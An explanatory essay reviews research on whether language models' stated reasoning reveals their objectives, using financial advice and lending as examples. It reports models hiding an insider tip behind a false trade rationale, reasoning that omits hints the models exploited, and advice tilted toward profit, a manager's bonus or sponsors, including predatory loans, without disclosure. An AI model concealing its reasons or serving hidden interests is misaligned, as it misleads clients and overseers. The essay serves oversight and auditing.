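An early experiment showed that a language model can give a false account of a financial decision without being told to. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as an autonomous stock trader for a simulated firm that was doing badly and needed better results. The model then received an inside tip about a coming merger. Management had already indicated that it disapproved of insider trading.

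The model often bought the shares anyway. In its report to its manager, it attributed the trade to ordinary market considerations and left out the tip. It did mention the tip in a private text, unseen by the manager, where it worked through its next step.

The explanation the manager received would have seemed normal. The messages the model had received and the text it had written before trading contradicted that explanation, but a firm that keeps only final explanations would have had no record of either.

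GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers designed the scenario to put it under pressure. The experiment shows that such concealment is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary work or in current models.

### How often stated reasoning leaves out what mattered

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is useful for oversight only if it mentions what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

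The researchers also trained a model on tasks where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most of these tasks its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. This comes closer to the question of goals because training gave the model an objective that its reasoning almost never revealed.

Suppose an advice tool's reasoning mentioned the firm's commission in only 25% of the cases where commission influenced the recommendation, and that well-aimed tools never gave commission as a reason. A recommendation that didn't mention commission would then raise the bank's odds that the tool is well aimed from 9:1 to only 12:1. The 25% is the rate for planted hints, and it is unknown whether it carries over to commissions.

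Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models which reason at length are generally more faithful on ordinary questions, but not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments.

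*Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability". A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its text omits key factors, and model families differ sharply in this respect. A fund recommendation has this fault if it correctly describes the client's investment horizon but leaves out the commission.

### The case for stated reasoning

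The hint experiments measure failures in a situation designed to produce them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models follow planted cues less often, so such tests are becoming less informative. The researchers instead tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases.

They gave 18 models yes-or-no tasks based on real datasets, for example whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

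Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers correctly predict 80% of answers without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanation made every answer predictable.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from all 18 models helped observers, with gains of 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, the observers' accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The results were similar when they read the models' reasoning texts instead of the explanations written for users.

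Explanations also help people predict a model's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models predict a model's answers to altered general-knowledge questions, and both groups were more accurate with explanations. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions and on who was predicting. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one, which had predicted better without explanations.

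These results are a good reason not to discard stated reasoning. On average, a bank that reads its tool's explanations will predict the tool's behaviour better than one that does not. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 7% for the most capable ones.

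In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation presented the principle as the model's objective, but the second choice showed that the model had not followed it.

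If a loan assistant writes "I weigh only the applicant's finances", a bank can test that statement with the same method by changing only the applicant's name or sex. In the income task, changing sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changing education and occupation did. This suggests that most of the errors in that task came from the difficulty of describing how relevant facts combine, rather than from hiding a bias.

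Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanation contains information about its decisions that another model could not supply. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families showed smaller drops. A model's own explanation was consistently better, so it seems to contain some of this information. But the other model's explanation was nearly as good, so most of the benefit came from a sensible account of the case that another system could also have written.

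That limits what we can conclude about goals from the results. A tool pursuing goals its users didn't intend could write the same sensible account and be predictable in ordinary cases. The models in these tasks also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how such an incentive would affect explanations.

### Tests in which someone stands to gain

Financial tests of language models have begun to include an incentive to favour somebody's interests. They show that advice can shift towards those interests while each explanation remains plausible on its own.

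*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight language models in the role of a financial operations assistant at an invented manufacturer. Each model reviewed a document containing an ambiguous warning, such as a rise in workplace accidents from one to two to four over three quarters, with a reassuring comment from an internal expert. In some trials, each model also received a paragraph of instructions that made profitability its primary objective and warned against both unnecessary alarms and missed risks.

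Over 3,600 trials, this paragraph raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share of answers that recommended taking the matter to the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Three of the eight models barely changed their answers.

More than 99% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit objective. With the objective, the share of texts that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, while the share that used them to support telling the board fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. A reviewer who checked only whether the model had considered the risk would have passed nearly every text.

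The models may simply have been following instructions. An equally forceful instruction about safety produced no comparable shift, which is evidence against this explanation. But that evidence is not conclusive, because the company's policies already told the models to report worrying safety trends to the board, so a further instruction may have added little. Either way, the firm has a problem, because fewer warnings reached its directors after it wrote a sentence about profit.

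The test was repeated in five other industries. In investment management, the share of dismissive answers rose from 66.7% to 76.7%. That rise could be chance on its own, but the rise across all five industries was larger.

A goal can also come from the situation, without anyone stating it. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models whether an invented company should cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to pass that target, and in the other half it would fall $30,000 short unless it made cuts. The models were told to be objective and that they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

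When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, and models that reported to the auditor increased theirs by 4.3 points. Some of this increase may be reasonable, because a company that expects to miss its income target has other reasons to save. The 3.8-point difference between the two groups reflects whom the model reports to, and it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

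Two further checks make the result more convincing. The effect disappeared when the decision concerned equipment, whose cost would not have affected operating income. In a follow-up with four models that all reported to the chief executive, the response to the bonus was 12.2 points when it went to the chief executive and 4.2 points when it went to a colleague. Still, only five of the eight original models clearly responded to the bonus when reporting to the chief executive. The panel also included older and smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini, so the figures don't show how large the effect is in the strongest current systems.

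In one trial, the AI system calculated in its reasoning text that ending a research programme would secure the bonus, and added that the bonus should not be the main reason. The recommendation sent to the chief executive cited the departure of the lead chemist and pressure on margins, but left out the bonus. So and Imas caution that the omission does not prove concealment, since a short recommendation leaves out many things. The chemist's departure was also a real risk, so a reader who saw only the recommendation would have no reason to object.

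Other recommendations openly gave the bonus as a reason for the cuts. Even when reporting to the auditor, models mentioned the bonus in 41% of their explanations in the trials where it was at stake. Reading stated reasons is therefore worthwhile because it can catch an openly stated improper aim, but it fails when the text gives only respectable reasons.

Advice to customers shows a similar pattern. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models that recommended flights for a company earning commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but left the decision to them. More than half the time, 18 of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much. A model that seldom favours the firm may still fail to disclose the firm's interest. Claude 4.5 Opus had recommended the more expensive flight in only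 28% of cases, but in a test of disclosure it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.1.

In the same study, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor's predatory loans in response to relevant requests 71% of the time.

A different kind of explanation, a comparison table, can help the client. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request for a comparison removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. A table shows the prices side by side, so the client can check the recommendation without trusting the reasons given for it. The remedy did not cover harmful sponsored products, such as the loans, where the client needs a warning more than a comparison.

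### Advice that mentions everything and uses one fact

A tool can also miss the intended goal without serving anyone else's interests. An investment adviser is supposed to consider a client's income, age, savings and investment horizon as well as her appetite for risk. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models do this. They created 1,000 artificial clients whose characteristics varied almost independently. They then asked four GPT models to build a portfolio for each client from 20 products and explain how the client's profile had led to it.

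They then fitted simpler models to the results to find which facts predicted the recommendations. The client's stated risk tolerance carried between 54% and 88% of the weight in predicting how much she was advised to put into shares, and her income carried little. The weight was spread more evenly in GPT-5.4, the newest and largest of the four, than in GPT-4o.

According to earlier research cited by Ross and Lo, following a client's stated risk tolerance is broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo object that suitability also depends on how much risk the client can afford. A 64-year-old with few savings who describes herself as "aggressive" may be unable to recover from a loss.

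Each portfolio came with a fluent explanation, but reading the explanations one at a time would not have revealed the pattern. An explanation can mention a client's age even if her age did not affect the portfolio. The adviser can check whether it did by changing the age to 34 and asking again.

A language model may also favour some investments over others without being told to. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) describes a case in which a firm wants to concentrate on energy companies but its model keeps favouring technology companies. No document states that objective because nobody chose it.

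### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

To measure how well a test detects a bad objective, researchers need a system whose objective they already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model with a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers taught their model about errors in reward models, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that the training had not rewarded.

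Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it. They examined the model's internal workings, searched its training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers.

That team was in much the same position as a bank that rents a model from a supplier. The result suggests that access to training data and model internals, which suppliers are often unwilling to give, matters a great deal for finding an undisclosed interest. But it comes from one team and one artificial objective, so it does not show that an outsider can never succeed.

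A bank could use the method on a small scale by adding a preference for profitable funds to a copy of its advice tool, then checking whether its reviewers and tests detect the change. If 80 of 100 explanations from the altered copy pass review, the bank can use 80% as an estimate of the figure it lacked in the Bayesian example. The estimate applies only to the kind of bad objective the bank planted, and a subtler one could be harder to detect.

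### What a firm should collect besides explanations

A good explanation is weak evidence that an AI system has a good objective, so a firm also needs other kinds of evidence. Each kind misses different problems.

| Evidence | Credit model | Advice tool | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed objective | "Predicts default within two years; does not assess affordability" | "Ranks funds by suitability and cost; the firm's revenue has no weight" | An aim the tool learned from past data without anyone intending it |
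| Changed-input tests | Add £400 of monthly childcare costs | Swap what the firm earns on two funds | Changes that nobody tried |
| Records of actions | Inputs, model version, score and final decision | Instructions and data received, funds considered and rejected | Anything the firm did not log |
| Outcomes for clients | Hardship among borrowers, including those who repaid | Returns after costs, compared with a cheaper equivalent | Harm that appears only years later |

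A disclosed objective is the easiest of these to obtain. The lender would have seen from it at once that the care assistant's score contained no judgement about affordability. For a language model, the disclosure should include the instructions the firm added, since one paragraph was enough to change the results in So's experiment.

Changed-input tests check whether the system behaves as disclosed. Suppose the firm takes 200 client files and swaps the revenue it earns on two funds, keeping the clients' costs the same. Because a language model's answers vary, the firm also runs the original files a second time. If the recommendation changes in 6 of the 200 repeat runs and in 46 of the 200 swapped files, the swap accounts for about 40 changes. The firm's revenue therefore affects about one recommendation in five, even if the system's explanations give other reasons.

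The swap cannot test the tool trained on past sales, because revenue is not one of its inputs. For that tool, the firm has to select clients for whom the less profitable fund is clearly more suitable and count how often the tool recommends it. A person, rather than the tool, must judge which fund is more suitable.

So and Imas propose a similar test for tools that work for a particular manager. The tester keeps the task the same, varies whether the manager's incentives agree with the organisation's, and measures how far the recommendation moves. So and Imas's experiments also suggest that naming the conflict in the instructions helps. When the instructions identified the bonus as a conflict that must not influence the recommendation, its effect fell from 9.7 to 1.9 percentage points in the four models tested. A general request to identify conflicts was much less reliable.

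Checking many recommendations together can reveal a pattern that no single recommendation shows. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) checked the financial advisory firms that language models recommended against an official register. When the models answered from memory, 39.4% of the recommended firms that could be matched to the register had disclosed misconduct, compared with 14.8% expected for firms of their size. When the models searched the web first, the pattern reversed, and they tended to recommend firms with cleaner records. Finding the problem, and a setting that avoided it, did not require knowing why the models preferred certain firms.

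However, a lender has to look for the right outcome. If it judges its credit model only by defaults, it uses the same objective that left out affordability, and the care assistant will again count as a success. To learn that she could not afford the loan, the bank would have to ask her how she managed the repayments.
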